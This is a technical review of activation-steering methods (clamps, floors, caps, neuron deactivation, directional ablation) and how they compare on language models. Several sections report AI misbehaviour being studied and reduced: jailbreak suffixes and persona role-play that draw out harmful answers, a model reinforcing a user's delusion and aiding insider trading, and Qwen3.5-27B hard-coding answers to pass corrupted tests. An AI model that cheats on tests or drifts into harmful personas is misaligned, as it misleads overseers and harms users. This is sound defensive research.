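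The philosophy clamp also affected refusal. In the sample of 250 prompts, the unedited model refused about 58 per cent of the unsafe prompts and 6 per cent of the safe ones. With the philosophy feature at 12, it refused both kinds at nearly the same rate, 34 and 30 per cent. Some of these "refusals" may have been philosophical digressions that the judging model misclassified. Either way, the damage does not seem specific to safety features. However, both features came from the same small SAE at one early layer, and a larger SAE might allow more precise edits. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, with a different SAE, showed the same kind of trade-off. A clamp at 2.5 increased refusals of unsafe prompts from 60 to 80 per cent and lowered the GSM8K score from 79 to 61.

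The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the clamp value. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features both at 12, GSM8K accuracy fell to 8 per cent and MMLU accuracy to 26 per cent, about what guessing among four answers would give. With both at 4, GSM8K accuracy was 84 per cent, slightly higher than without clamping, and MMLU accuracy fell by only three points.

Those gentle clamps still helped against one type of attack, in which the attacker adds an optimised string of characters after a harmful request to make the model comply. The attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time on the unedited model and 13 per cent with both features clamped at 4. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such strings work by suppressing the refusal features. If so, clamping helps because it overwrites the features' values, so the attacker cannot lower them.

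A refusal feature doesn't need to be active on most prompts, though, so the team proposed clamping it only when a separate classifier judges a prompt to be risky. One-sided clamps also limit the edit, because they change an activation only when it is past a set bound.

### Floors, caps and ranges

Floors and caps act only on one side of a threshold, τ. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, who use caps to make a model cheat less on coding tasks, give these formulas:

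Floor: h ← h + max(0, τ − p)v, so p′ = max(p, τ)

Cap: h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v, so p′ = min(p, τ)

A floor does nothing on tokens where p is already at or above τ, and a cap does nothing where p is at or below it. A minimum clamp is a floor under another name, usually on an SAE feature. Combining a floor at a with a cap at b keeps the value within a range, and leaves every token alone whose value already lies between them:

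Range: p′ = min(max(p, a), b)

For the earlier sentence about baseball, where the feature had values of 0, 4 and 9, the rules give these results, with the push in brackets.

| Edit | "the", p = 0 | "team", p = 4 | "pitcher", p = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp at 6 | 6 (+6) | 6 (+2) | 6 (−3) |
| Floor at 6 | 6 (+6) | 6 (+2) | 9 (0) |
| Cap at 6 | 0 (0) | 4 (0) | 6 (−3) |
| Range from 3 to 6 | 3 (+3) | 4 (0) | 6 (−3) |

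Floors and caps avoid the change of sign, because a floor only raises a value and a cap only lowers it. They also preserve the variation on one side of the threshold, but still erase it on the other. For example, the floor at 6 gives "the" and "team" the same value.

The share of tokens that a one-sided clamp acts on depends on its threshold and its purpose. A cap on something rare, such as signs of cheating, can leave nearly every token unchanged. A floor that introduces a concept usually acts on most tokens, since most have little of the concept to begin with. For an SAE feature that is nearly always off, a floor above zero acts on almost every token, and the result is close to addition. Floors make more sense for a quality that the model normally has and occasionally loses.

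### Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

The helpful assistant persona is one such quality. Chat models adopt it by default, but can drift from it when a user asks them to play a character or leads them into a long emotional conversation. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tried to prevent this drift with a floor.

They first had three open models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, such as a ghost, a jester or a consultant, and also while behaving normally. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the normal answers minus the average for the characters. A high projection onto it means that the model is acting as its usual assistant self. At each chosen layer, they then applied

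h ← h − v · min(p − τ, 0)

If p is below τ, the minimum is negative, and subtracting it adds (τ − p)v. If p is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Lu and colleagues call the method activation capping, though by the definitions above it is a floor. Both names fit, because a floor of τ on the projection onto v is the same as a cap of −τ on the projection onto −v.

To set τ, the team collected the projections from the answers used to find the axis, 912,000 in all, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It is close to the average for normal assistant answers, so the floor probably adjusts many ordinary replies slightly and adjusts replies that have drifted by more.

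Capping a single layer was not enough to produce useful effects. One likely reason is that later layers can write the unwanted persona back into the residual stream. The best setting capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues tested the floor on 1,100 prompts, each combining a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Without any edit, the models gave harmful responses to between 65 and 89 per cent of such prompts, depending on the model. The floor reduced that rate by nearly 60 per cent in relative terms, so a model that started at 80 per cent would still give harmful responses to about 32 per cent of the prompts.

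They measured side effects with four benchmarks:

- IFEval, 541 problems on following instructions
- MMLU Pro, 1,400 questions on general knowledge
- GSM8K, 1,000 mathematics problems
- EQ-Bench, 171 problems on emotional intelligence, which the team included because they suspected the floor might weaken such skills

Lu and colleagues report no overall loss of performance, and some settings slightly improved some scores. This result is much better than that of O'Brien and colleagues, and it doesn't rest on multiple-choice tests alone. However, the studies differ in the model, direction, layers and type of attack, so the floor may not explain the whole difference. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold by their results on these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, which tends to make the chosen setting look a little better than it would on new tests.

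They also replayed several conversations with the floor in place. In one, unedited Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. With the floor, it answered the same messages more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, Qwen had played a broker who helps with insider trading. With the floor, it still took the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. None of the models tested was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models of those kinds.

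All of the calibration was in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured where Qwen 3 32B's normal answers lie along the English axis in 31 languages. The average was above the threshold only in English. In the other 30 languages it was below, so the floor would push the model's typical state even when nothing had gone wrong. The gap was generally larger for languages with less text on the web.

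The right direction also varied by language. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis for each language and measured its cosine similarity to the English one, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. A Swahili speaker would therefore tend to get a larger push, and in a direction that fits the Swahili assistant less well. Yoo and colleagues did not generate text with the floor in place, so it is unknown whether this harms the answers. They suggest calibrating the threshold separately for each language.

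## Deactivating neurons and removing directions

Researchers deactivate units to take something out of a model, such as a language or a category of news, or to find out which units a behaviour depends on. Many papers call this ablation or masking. Deactivating a set S of neurons in one layer, with activations aⱼ and output vectors wⱼ, gives

h ← h − (sum of aⱼwⱼ over S)

The edit has no coefficient. Its strength depends on which neurons are in S and how many there are, so most of the effort goes into choosing them.

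### Choosing the neurons

Researchers usually start with texts labelled by concept, record every neuron's activation on them, and rank the neurons by how closely they seem tied to the target concept. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared ranking neurons by activation size, by using a classifier trained on the activations, and by comparing activations directly without a classifier. Ranking by size suppressed the target concept most, but all three methods also damaged other concepts.

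A neuron that is highly active on French text may be equally active on German. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, therefore scored each neuron by how well its average activation on a text separated one language from five others. For each of six languages, they kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. The low-scoring neurons tend to be less active on that language than on the others. Any two languages shared fewer than 5 per cent of their neurons.

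Neither approach checks whether the neurons have a causal effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, looked for neurons and similar units whose output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". They then edited each one in four models as the models judged whether statements were true. In each model, only one or two units reliably supported the correct verdict. Others had no effect or worked against it, although their output vectors looked just as relevant.

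Another option is to trace a circuit, the set of units that together produce a given output. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026).

### Zero or the average

Zero is the normal state for an SAE feature, but it may not be for a neuron. If a neuron's activation stays near 3 on all text, later layers have learned to work with that constant contribution, and deactivation takes it away. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing each activation with its average, āⱼ, over some reference texts:

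h ← h + (sum of (āⱼ − aⱼ)wⱼ over S)

Mean ablation removes only the neuron's variation. Caples used it for this reason when looking for circuits of SAE features. In a task made up of Python code, the features that mark text as Python are the same in every example, so mean ablation leaves their contribution in place. Zero ablation would remove that contribution, and the circuit would then have to include those features.

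Zero and the average can both push a model further than intended. Ahmad and colleagues show this with pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. For a given neuron, let m be the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the false one minus its activation on the true one. If the model reads the true statement while a researcher holds the neuron at v, the neuron receives a "dose" of

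λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about truth, and −1 gives it the value it would have on the false statement. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of λ = 2 × 4/(−4) = −2. The neuron's activation then indicates "false" more strongly than it would on a false statement.

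Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from 0. If a neuron's average activation is 4 and its activations on one pair are 4.5 and 4.3, the dose for that pair is −4, because even a small shift is large relative to the 0.2 difference between the two activations.

### Removing everything along a direction

Deactivating a neuron removes only what that neuron writes. Directional ablation removes everything along a direction v, whichever part of the model wrote it:

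h ← h − (h · v)v

The projection p becomes zero, and everything perpendicular to v stays the same. In the table's invented example, one neuron supplies part of a concept's projection and other components supply the rest.

| | Along v | At right angles to v |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's contribution | 3 | 4 |
| All other contributions | 6 | 1 |
| Unedited total | 9 | 5 |
| After deactivating the neuron | 6 | 1 |
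| After ablating v | 0 | 5 |

Deactivating the neuron leaves two-thirds of the concept in place and removes most of another concept. Directional ablation removes the intended concept but, like addition, also shifts any concept whose direction overlaps with v.

Later layers can write along v again, so keeping the projection at zero requires repeating the removal after every attention and MLP block. A researcher can instead make the removal permanent by replacing each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, including the token embeddings, with W − v(vᵀW), and removing the v component from any constants that layers add to the stream. The model then cannot write along v. Directional ablation also has a mean version, which sets the projection to its average instead of zero.

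### When the unit is already silent

Setting a unit's activation to zero changes nothing if it is already zero. Interpretability researchers have discussed online whether this makes deactivation a conditional edit. One attributed the mild side effects of a form of SAE steering to its doing nothing unless the feature fires, whereas a prompt is present on every input. Another asked whether the same isn't true whenever someone clamps a feature to zero.

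The discussion grouped removing a direction with deactivating neurons, because the amount removed depends on the residual stream and removal should do little harm where the direction is absent. The amount added in addition does not depend on the residual stream, so addition probably always has side effects.

The protection this gives depends on how well the unit detects its concept. If a feature for French also fires on English restaurant menus, deactivating it will change how the model handles those menus too. If the feature fails to fire on half of all French text, deactivating it will have no effect on that half.

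In the four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be positive or negative, so it is seldom exactly zero. Deactivating a neuron therefore changes its activation on nearly every token, though usually by very little.

These weak activations mattered little in a test by Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire. Zeroing all but the strongest 8 per cent or so raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

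Other models depend more on their weaker neurons. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 models. Goodfire had excluded one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the same model needed 12 per cent of its active neurons instead of about 8. Models in the Gemma 3 family, which have no experts, needed from 38 per cent in the smallest to 22 per cent in the largest.

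These tests choose a new set of neurons at every token, whereas steering normally deactivates a fixed set. Using a fixed set is riskier because a neuron that is weak on most text can be strong on the few tokens where it matters.

### What replaces the removed content

Deactivation can make a concept less likely, but it doesn't control what the model outputs instead. If someone deactivates the neurons for business news in a classifier with four categories, the remaining neurons determine whether a business story is labelled world news, sport or technology. As the dose calculation shows, the deactivation may even favour a particular answer by accident.

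Kojima and colleagues wanted models to write in a chosen language, so they clamped each of that language's neurons to its median value on texts in the language, instead of setting it to zero. Deactivating the French neurons would only have discouraged French, and the model would have written in some other language.

With no prompt, the average share of texts in the target language across the six languages rose from 9 to 88 per cent in the small multilingual model XGLM-564M. It rose from 12 to 93 per cent in a BLOOM model but only from 15 to 36 per cent in Llama 2 7B, which was trained on little text in any language but English. The edit changed fewer than 1 per cent of each model's neurons. A text could count as a success and still be poor, as with one Spanish sample that was little more than a repetitive list of South American countries.

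Part of the effect came from turning neurons down. In BLOOM, clamping only the 1,000 neurons most active on Chinese lowered the share of Chinese texts from 6 to 1 per cent, while clamping only the 1,000 least active raised it to 89 per cent. Suppression can therefore help produce a specific result if the researcher knows which values to aim for.

### Neurons that serve several concepts

Deactivating a neuron removes everything it does, wanted or not. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative signs of its activation. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of poles have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related functions. Deactivation silences both poles, while capping the activation at zero would silence only the positive one.

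Even a neuron that responds mainly to one topic also responds weakly to related ones. For example, one neuron might respond strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so deactivating it would also remove its small contribution to how the model processes text about them.

Haider and colleagues found much more sharing, but they use "neuron" differently, to mean one entry of the vector that a layer passes on. Each entry is the residual stream's projection onto one axis, so setting it to zero is directional ablation along that axis and removes what every earlier component added there. In GPT-2, the 30 per cent of entries most active for positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those most active for negative reviews.

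The same entry often took different values for different concepts, though, and NeuronLens, their method, makes use of this. For each entry, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values on texts about the target concept. It then sets the entry to zero only when the current value lies between

μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ

If the values for business news have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, the range runs from 5.5 to 10.5. A value of 6 is inside the range and becomes zero, while a value of 4 is outside it and doesn't change. For a normal distribution, which the target's values roughly follow, the range covers almost 99 per cent of values.

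The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, with the edit applied to 30 per cent of the entries at the second-to-last layer. The tasks were to classify news into four categories, short texts by emotion, and encyclopedia articles into 14 categories. Accuracy changes are in percentage points. Without any edit, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.0 and the MMLU score was 53 per cent.

| Task | Values set to zero | Target class | Other classes | Perplexity | MMLU |
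|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | All | −93.4 | −66.0 | 12.8 | 51.0% |
| News | In range | −93.5 | −48.4 | 8.0 | 53.3% |
| Emotions | All | −79.5 | −69.6 | 11.6 | 52.6% |
| Emotions | In range | −79.7 | −59.4 | 8.1 | 52.6% |
| Articles | All | −99.2 | −91.2 | 12.2 | 50.7% |
| Articles | In range | −98.6 | −66.3 | 7.9 | 53.5% |

Limiting the edit to a range removed the target class just as thoroughly and did much less general damage. But accuracy on the other news categories still fell by 48 points, probably because the ranges for different categories overlap a good deal in this model.

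GPT-2, which Haider and colleagues had trained on each task, did much better. When they removed one category of article, accuracy on the others fell by 1.5 points with the range and 15.4 points with full deactivation. On news, accuracy on the other categories fell by 6.3 points with the range and 15.5 points with full deactivation, but the model's confidence in its answers there fell further with the range.

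Limiting replacement to a range mattered more than the choice of replacement value. Replacing whole entries with a mean raised Llama's perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8, compared with 4.6 to 5.8 for zero. This is surprising if the mean is supposed to disrupt the model less, and is possibly because a mean from one kind of text does not suit another. When replacement was limited to the range, using the mean raised perplexity by less than 0.7. The best version reduced each value by an amount that depended on its distance from the concept's mean, and raised perplexity by 0.4 to 0.6.

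### Facts spread over many neurons

Many neurons can support the same fact, so switching off one or two of them often has little effect. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to see which ones a model relied on to recall a fact. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got the fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and they formed several separate paths to the answer.

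A person can still interpret these neurons' roles, which helps in understanding how a model recalls a fact. But it is hard to remove one fact without affecting others, because a neuron that represents a related concept probably also helps the model recall other facts about that concept. Deactivating enough neurons to stop the model recalling one fact is therefore likely to weaken its recall of related facts.

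Some behaviours depend on far fewer neurons. In Llama 3 8B, Ahmad and colleagues set a single neuron to the value it would have had on the opposite statement. This reduced the model's margin in favour of the correct verdict, summed over a true and a false statement, from 7.8 to 3.7. In three other models, the same edit to two neurons removed 54 to 57 per cent of the margin. The models still favoured the correct verdict on average.

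### Later layers that compensate

When a researcher removes part of a model, other parts often make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, a method called resample ablation. They then measured how much each later layer contributed to the top answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

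After a layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the model, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. If a layer there had contributed 2 points to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6 points, so the layer would look much less important than it was.

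Earlier researchers had suspected that the effect came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but DeepMind had trained this model without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect for single attention heads across the whole range of pretraining text, though it was imperfect and noisy. The paper traced the MLP layers' part in the effect to a small set of neurons that erase what earlier components have written.

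Ahmad and colleagues argue that no backup needs to switch on. On their account, some later units always oppose the verdict, in proportion to how strongly the main neurons support it. They write a later unit's contribution to the correct verdict as

contribution = b + γλ

where λ is the dose given to the main neurons, and b and γ are constants for that unit. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight. With invented values of b = 1 and γ = −2, the unit takes 1 away from the correct verdict in the unedited model, where λ = 1. It adds 1 once the main neurons carry no information, at λ = 0. An ablation experiment would record a gain of 2 and could mistake it for a backup switching on.

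Of the 81 units that the main neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. These results come from one task with a one-word answer, so they may not hold for longer text.

Other evidence suggests that reduced opposition to the answer explains only part of self-repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers deactivated GPT-2 XL's ten highest-ranked retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the answer supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. Another 0.51 came from a net increase in support from other components, and the rest from the final rescaling. This need not contradict Ahmad and colleagues, since a counterweight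 can end up supporting the answer.

Compensation also makes it harder to choose what to deactivate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one alone. This ranking scored only 0.60 at identifying the eight known backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.94 when the researchers removed the three main heads first and ranked the others by how much their importance grew. A similar procedure might find backup neurons, but deactivating them too would remove whatever else they do.

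Directional ablation at every layer stops later layers from compensating by restoring the concept along v, but they can still raise the same answer's score along other directions.

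## Experiments that compare the methods on the same model

No published study seems to have compared addition, clamping and deactivation on one model at matched strength over many concepts. Wu and colleagues compared addition with clamping on hundreds of concepts but did not test deactivation. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used all three edits, but only to control which language a model writes in. Meek and colleagues measured how far addition and caps moved the activations, but mainly tried to change one behaviour. Some of the results conflict, perhaps partly because of how each team set its strengths.

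### Addition and clamping in AxBench

Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, two open Google models, at two layers each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features and steered with the feature each one described. The models wrote up to 128 tokens in reply to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o mini then rated each reply on the concept, the instruction and fluency, for a combined score from 0 to 2.

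The strength of an edit was a factor times the feature's largest recorded activation. If that maximum is 30, a factor of 2 means adding 60 times the decoder vector, or clamping the feature to 60. Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors for each concept, which for clamping ran from 0.4 to 100. They chose the best factor on five instructions and scored it on five others. This compares each edit at its own best strength for each concept, which is fairer than using the same factor for both.

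The table shows the overall scores for addition, plain clamping and minimum clamping (a floor on the feature). The win rate is the share of concepts on which an edit beat addition, with ties counting as half.

| Edit | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50% |
| Plain clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.093 | 42% |
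| Minimum clamping | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 41% |

The paper reports an average of 0.088 for plain clamping, but the four scores beside it average 0.093. With either figure, the two kinds of clamping score about the same, and both score well below addition.

All of these scores are very low compared with prompting, which averaged 0.894 on the same test. A reply's combined score is either zero or at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most one reply in six scored above zero on all three of concept, instruction and fluency. For clamping it was at most one in ten, so both methods usually failed.

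The gap between addition and clamping is still surprising, because an SAE feature is off at nearly every token, and wherever it is off, adding 60 times its vector and clamping it to 60 are the same edit. The sign flips that Duan worries about, where a clamp pushes a strongly active feature down, can't be the main cause, because minimum clamping never pushes a feature down and did no better overall than plain clamping.

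One possible cause is the formula Wu and colleagues give for clamping. It computes the feature's current value as the dot product of the activation with the encoder's vector, leaving out the encoder's constant and the step that sets weak values to zero. This may be shorthand, but if their code did the same, the current value would almost never be zero, and clamping would shift the activation by a different amount at nearly every token.

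That might also explain another result, which Wu and colleagues call odd. Small clamp values had much the same effect as large ones, in that replies contained more of the concept and followed the instruction less closely. Suppose, hypothetically, that a feature has a maximum of 10 and its raw dot product is −40 on a typical token. Clamping it to 4, or 0.4 times the maximum, raises it by 44, and clamping it to 20 raises it by 60, so even the smallest setting is a large edit. Only checking the code could confirm whether this explains the result.

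The average for plain clamping rose from 0.062 on the 2B model to 0.123 on the 9B model, while addition stayed at about 0.165 on both. The SAEs changed along with the model size, so this result doesn't show that clamping needs a bigger model. For the 9B model, Wu and colleagues had SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version they were steering. For the 2B model, they had to use SAEs trained on the base version, before instruction tuning.

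A mismatch like this should hurt clamping more than addition. Addition uses only the decoder vector, while clamping also uses the encoder to measure the feature's current value, and an encoder trained on one version of a model may measure that value inaccurately in another.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) found that clamping worked better than addition. Louapre aimed to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a single SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower in layer 15 of 32. The feature's largest recorded activation was 4.77.

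Louapre first tested addition coefficients up to about 14 on 50 prompts to find the best one, using a decoder vector of length one. Below 5, the model behaved almost as usual. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more, but fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. At higher values, it produced strings like "E E E E", and even the concept score fell. The harmonic mean of the three scores was highest at 8.5, which is 1.8 times the feature's maximum and a little over half the typical length of an activation vector at that layer.

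The useful range of coefficients was narrow and depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and wrote gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

These strengths are far lower than Anthropic's. A clamp at 10 times the maximum, as in Golden Gate Claude, would be a strength of about 48 here, and Louapre got gibberish almost every time above 20. The reason for the difference is unclear, though Claude 3 Sonnet was probably a much larger model. Templeton and colleagues also hit a limit, but only at much higher multiples of the maximum. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), doubling the clamp strength from 10 to 20 pushed the model out of its normal operating range with every type of SAE tested.

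Louapre then tested addition at 8.5 on 400 prompts, with replies limited to 512 tokens and a language model again as the judge. Addition scored 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its harmonic mean averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for a system prompt telling the model to mention the tower in every reply.

Replacing addition with a clamp at 8.5 increased the concept score and the share of replies containing the word "Eiffel". Fluency and instruction following were no worse. Louapre charts these results without giving numbers, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

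The clamp reused the coefficient that Louapre had tuned for addition. This probably puts clamping at a disadvantage, since its own best value might be different. If the clamp acted on the SAE feature, sharing a coefficient also means the two edits differed only where the feature was already active. Where the feature was off, both edits raised it by 8.5. Where it was at its maximum, addition raised it by 8.5, to 13.3, while clamping raised it by only 3.7, to 8.5. In that case, clamping got more of the concept into the text with equal or smaller increases.

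Louapre suggests that addition may overshoot. Once the model has started writing about the tower, the feature turns on by itself, and steering adds another 8.5, for a total of 13.3. This explanation fits the sweep results well, since values in that range produced gibberish and a falling concept score. If it is right, clamping should also improve fluency, but Louapre reports only that fluency did not suffer.

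Louapre also hypothesizes that the model activates "suppressor" features that counteract the steering, and that clamping overrides them, but did not look for such features. Whether clamping would override them depends on which value is clamped. If suppression makes the activation point away from the tower's direction, the projection becomes negative, and a clamp on the projection pushes harder. A clamp on the SAE feature pushes no harder than addition does, because the encoder outputs zero instead of a negative value.

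Repetition was a large part of the fluency problem. The share of repeated three-word sequences correlated at −0.90 with the fluency score. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 and penalising words the model had already used improved fluency without reducing the concept score. Wu and colleagues did not use such a penalty because they thought it did not reflect normal use. Steering with two or eight Eiffel Tower features was only marginally better than steering with one.

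### Why the two studies disagree

The simplest explanation is that Louapre tested one concept, while AxBench averages over 500 per layer. Clamping did not lose on all of them. At layer 31 of the 9B model, its win rate against addition was 49.2 per cent, so someone who picked a single concept there could easily have found clamping ahead. The two results are compatible as long as Louapre's is not read as a general ranking.

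The choice of feature may explain why Louapre's scores were higher overall. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output, and uses this distinction to explain earlier studies' weak results. AxBench chose features by their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the feature that best detected each concept, addition scored slightly lower, at 0.157. Louapre also chose the feature by the texts that activated it, but could test it on Neuronpedia, a website for steering open models, and see that it had the intended effect.

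But a poor feature should hurt both addition and clamping, so feature choice does not explain why the ranking of the two methods reversed. The mismatched SAEs could explain it, but only for the 2B model. Reply length may also matter, because Louapre's replies were up to four times as long as those in AxBench, and a long reply about the Eiffel Tower gives addition more chances to overshoot.

AxBench is the stronger evidence for which edit works better on average, provided that its code clamps features in the usual way. Louapre's test is more useful for comparing the edits at a single strength, because its two edits differed only where the feature was active.

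### Forcing a language by adding or replacing

Gurgurov and colleagues worked with neurons instead of SAE features. They measured how often each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on text in each of 21 languages, and kept the neurons that were active mainly in one or two languages. At their broadest setting, the top 5 per cent, they found 1,965 neurons for German and 5,687 for Tibetan, but only 151 for English.

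They then asked the model six simple questions in every language and tried to force it to answer in a different one. A language classifier checked the result. In one successful case, the model was asked "Where are you from?" in Russian and replied in German that it came from Germany.

For each neuron of the target language, they computed the average activation b on text in that language. Addition changes the neuron's current activation a to a + b. Replacement sets it to b, which is a clamp at the average, similar to Kojima and colleagues' clamp at the median. A third method adds a difference-of-averages vector for the target language. They ran each method with and without deactivating the source language's neurons. The table shows how often the model answered in the target language.

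| Method | Alone, top 1% of neurons | Alone, top 5% | With deactivation, top 1% | With deactivation, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 30.5% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 55.4% |
| Replacement | 23.1% | 32.8% | 35.7% | 42.8% |
| Difference of averages | 28.5% | 37.5% | 40.5% | 51.2% |

Deactivating the source language added 10 to 14 points in every row, whatever the team did to the target language. Deactivation seems to make the old language less likely here, while the edit to the target language seems to determine what replaces it.

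Addition beat replacement at every setting. Gurgurov and colleagues think this is because addition disrupts the model less and keeps more of the original context. That may be right, but the two edits also differ in size, even though both use the same number b. Suppose a neuron for German has an average activation of 2 on German text. The table gives its new value in three situations, with the change in brackets.

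| Situation | Current value | Addition | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is reading Russian | 0 | 2 (+2) | 2 (+2) |
| It has begun to write German | 2 | 4 (+2) | 2 (0) |
| A token that strongly activates the neuron | 5 | 7 (+2) | 2 (−3) |

Once the model is writing German, replacement doesn't push it towards German on average and only flattens the neuron's variation. Addition keeps pushing it towards German and holds the neuron at about twice its normal level. Addition is therefore both the stronger edit and the one that preserves more information, and the experiment doesn't show which of these made it more successful.

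Changing more neurons did not close the gap between replacement and addition. Replacement levelled off at about 32 per cent between the top 4 and top 5 per cent of neurons, while addition reached 36.6 per cent with just the top 2 per cent. A useful test would be to replace each activation with twice its average. If replacement then matched addition, the size of the change in activation would be the more likely explanation for the gap.

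The classifier checked only the language of the answer. Gurgurov and colleagues say that the fluency of the forced answers still needs proper testing, so the higher success rate could come with worse text. Adding the target language's averages usually helped a little on translation, reading comprehension and similar tasks, but they did not run replacement on those tasks, so the two methods' side effects can't be compared. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were among the easier languages to force, and languages with little training text were harder.

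### Which language comes next

In another experiment, Gurgurov and colleagues suppressed languages one after another without promoting any replacement. They asked the model 70 questions in English and recorded the language of each answer.

| Languages turned down so far | Languages that appeared instead |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian, in a few cases |
| English and French | Mainly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
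| Also Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
| Also German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Some answers stayed in English, French or Spanish throughout. Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, behaved similarly but fell back on languages in a slightly different order. The order seems to reflect which languages the model already tends to use.

Setting the neurons to zero did not have the required effect, so the experiment used a stronger intervention and clamped them to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. Setting a neuron at 0.1 to zero moves it by only 0.1, but setting it to −1 moves it by 1.1. A negative clamp also changes the neuron on tokens where it was silent, which removes the main protection of deactivation, since setting a silent neuron to zero changes nothing. Zero may have been too weak partly because there are few English neurons,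 so the model must produce English with many neurons that it also uses for other languages.

### Addition, caps and floors against cheating

Meek and colleagues tried to stop Qwen3.5-27B from reward hacking, which here means cheating to pass the tests on a coding task. They used tasks with deliberately corrupted tests that an honest solution would fail. The model could either cheat, for example by hard-coding the expected answers, or submit an honest solution and fail. They also used the original tasks, with correct tests, to check whether steering harmed the model's ability to program.

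All the edits acted at layer 35, on every token of the model's reasoning. The team used three kinds of direction:

- A difference of averages between reasoning that cheats and reasoning that explicitly declines to.
- A trained vector that makes sentences declining to cheat more likely. They trained one version for addition and another for capping.
- A "rules" vector, built from passages where the model cites a written list of rules against cheating.

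Each setting had 60 runs, two for each of 30 tasks. The table shows a selection of the settings. The number after each edit is the amount added or the threshold, and "solved" refers to the original tasks. The signs differ because some directions point towards cheating and others away from it.

| Edit | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Difference of averages, cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
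| Difference of averages, cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Difference of averages, cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Difference of averages, add −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Difference of averages, add −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Trained vector, cap at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
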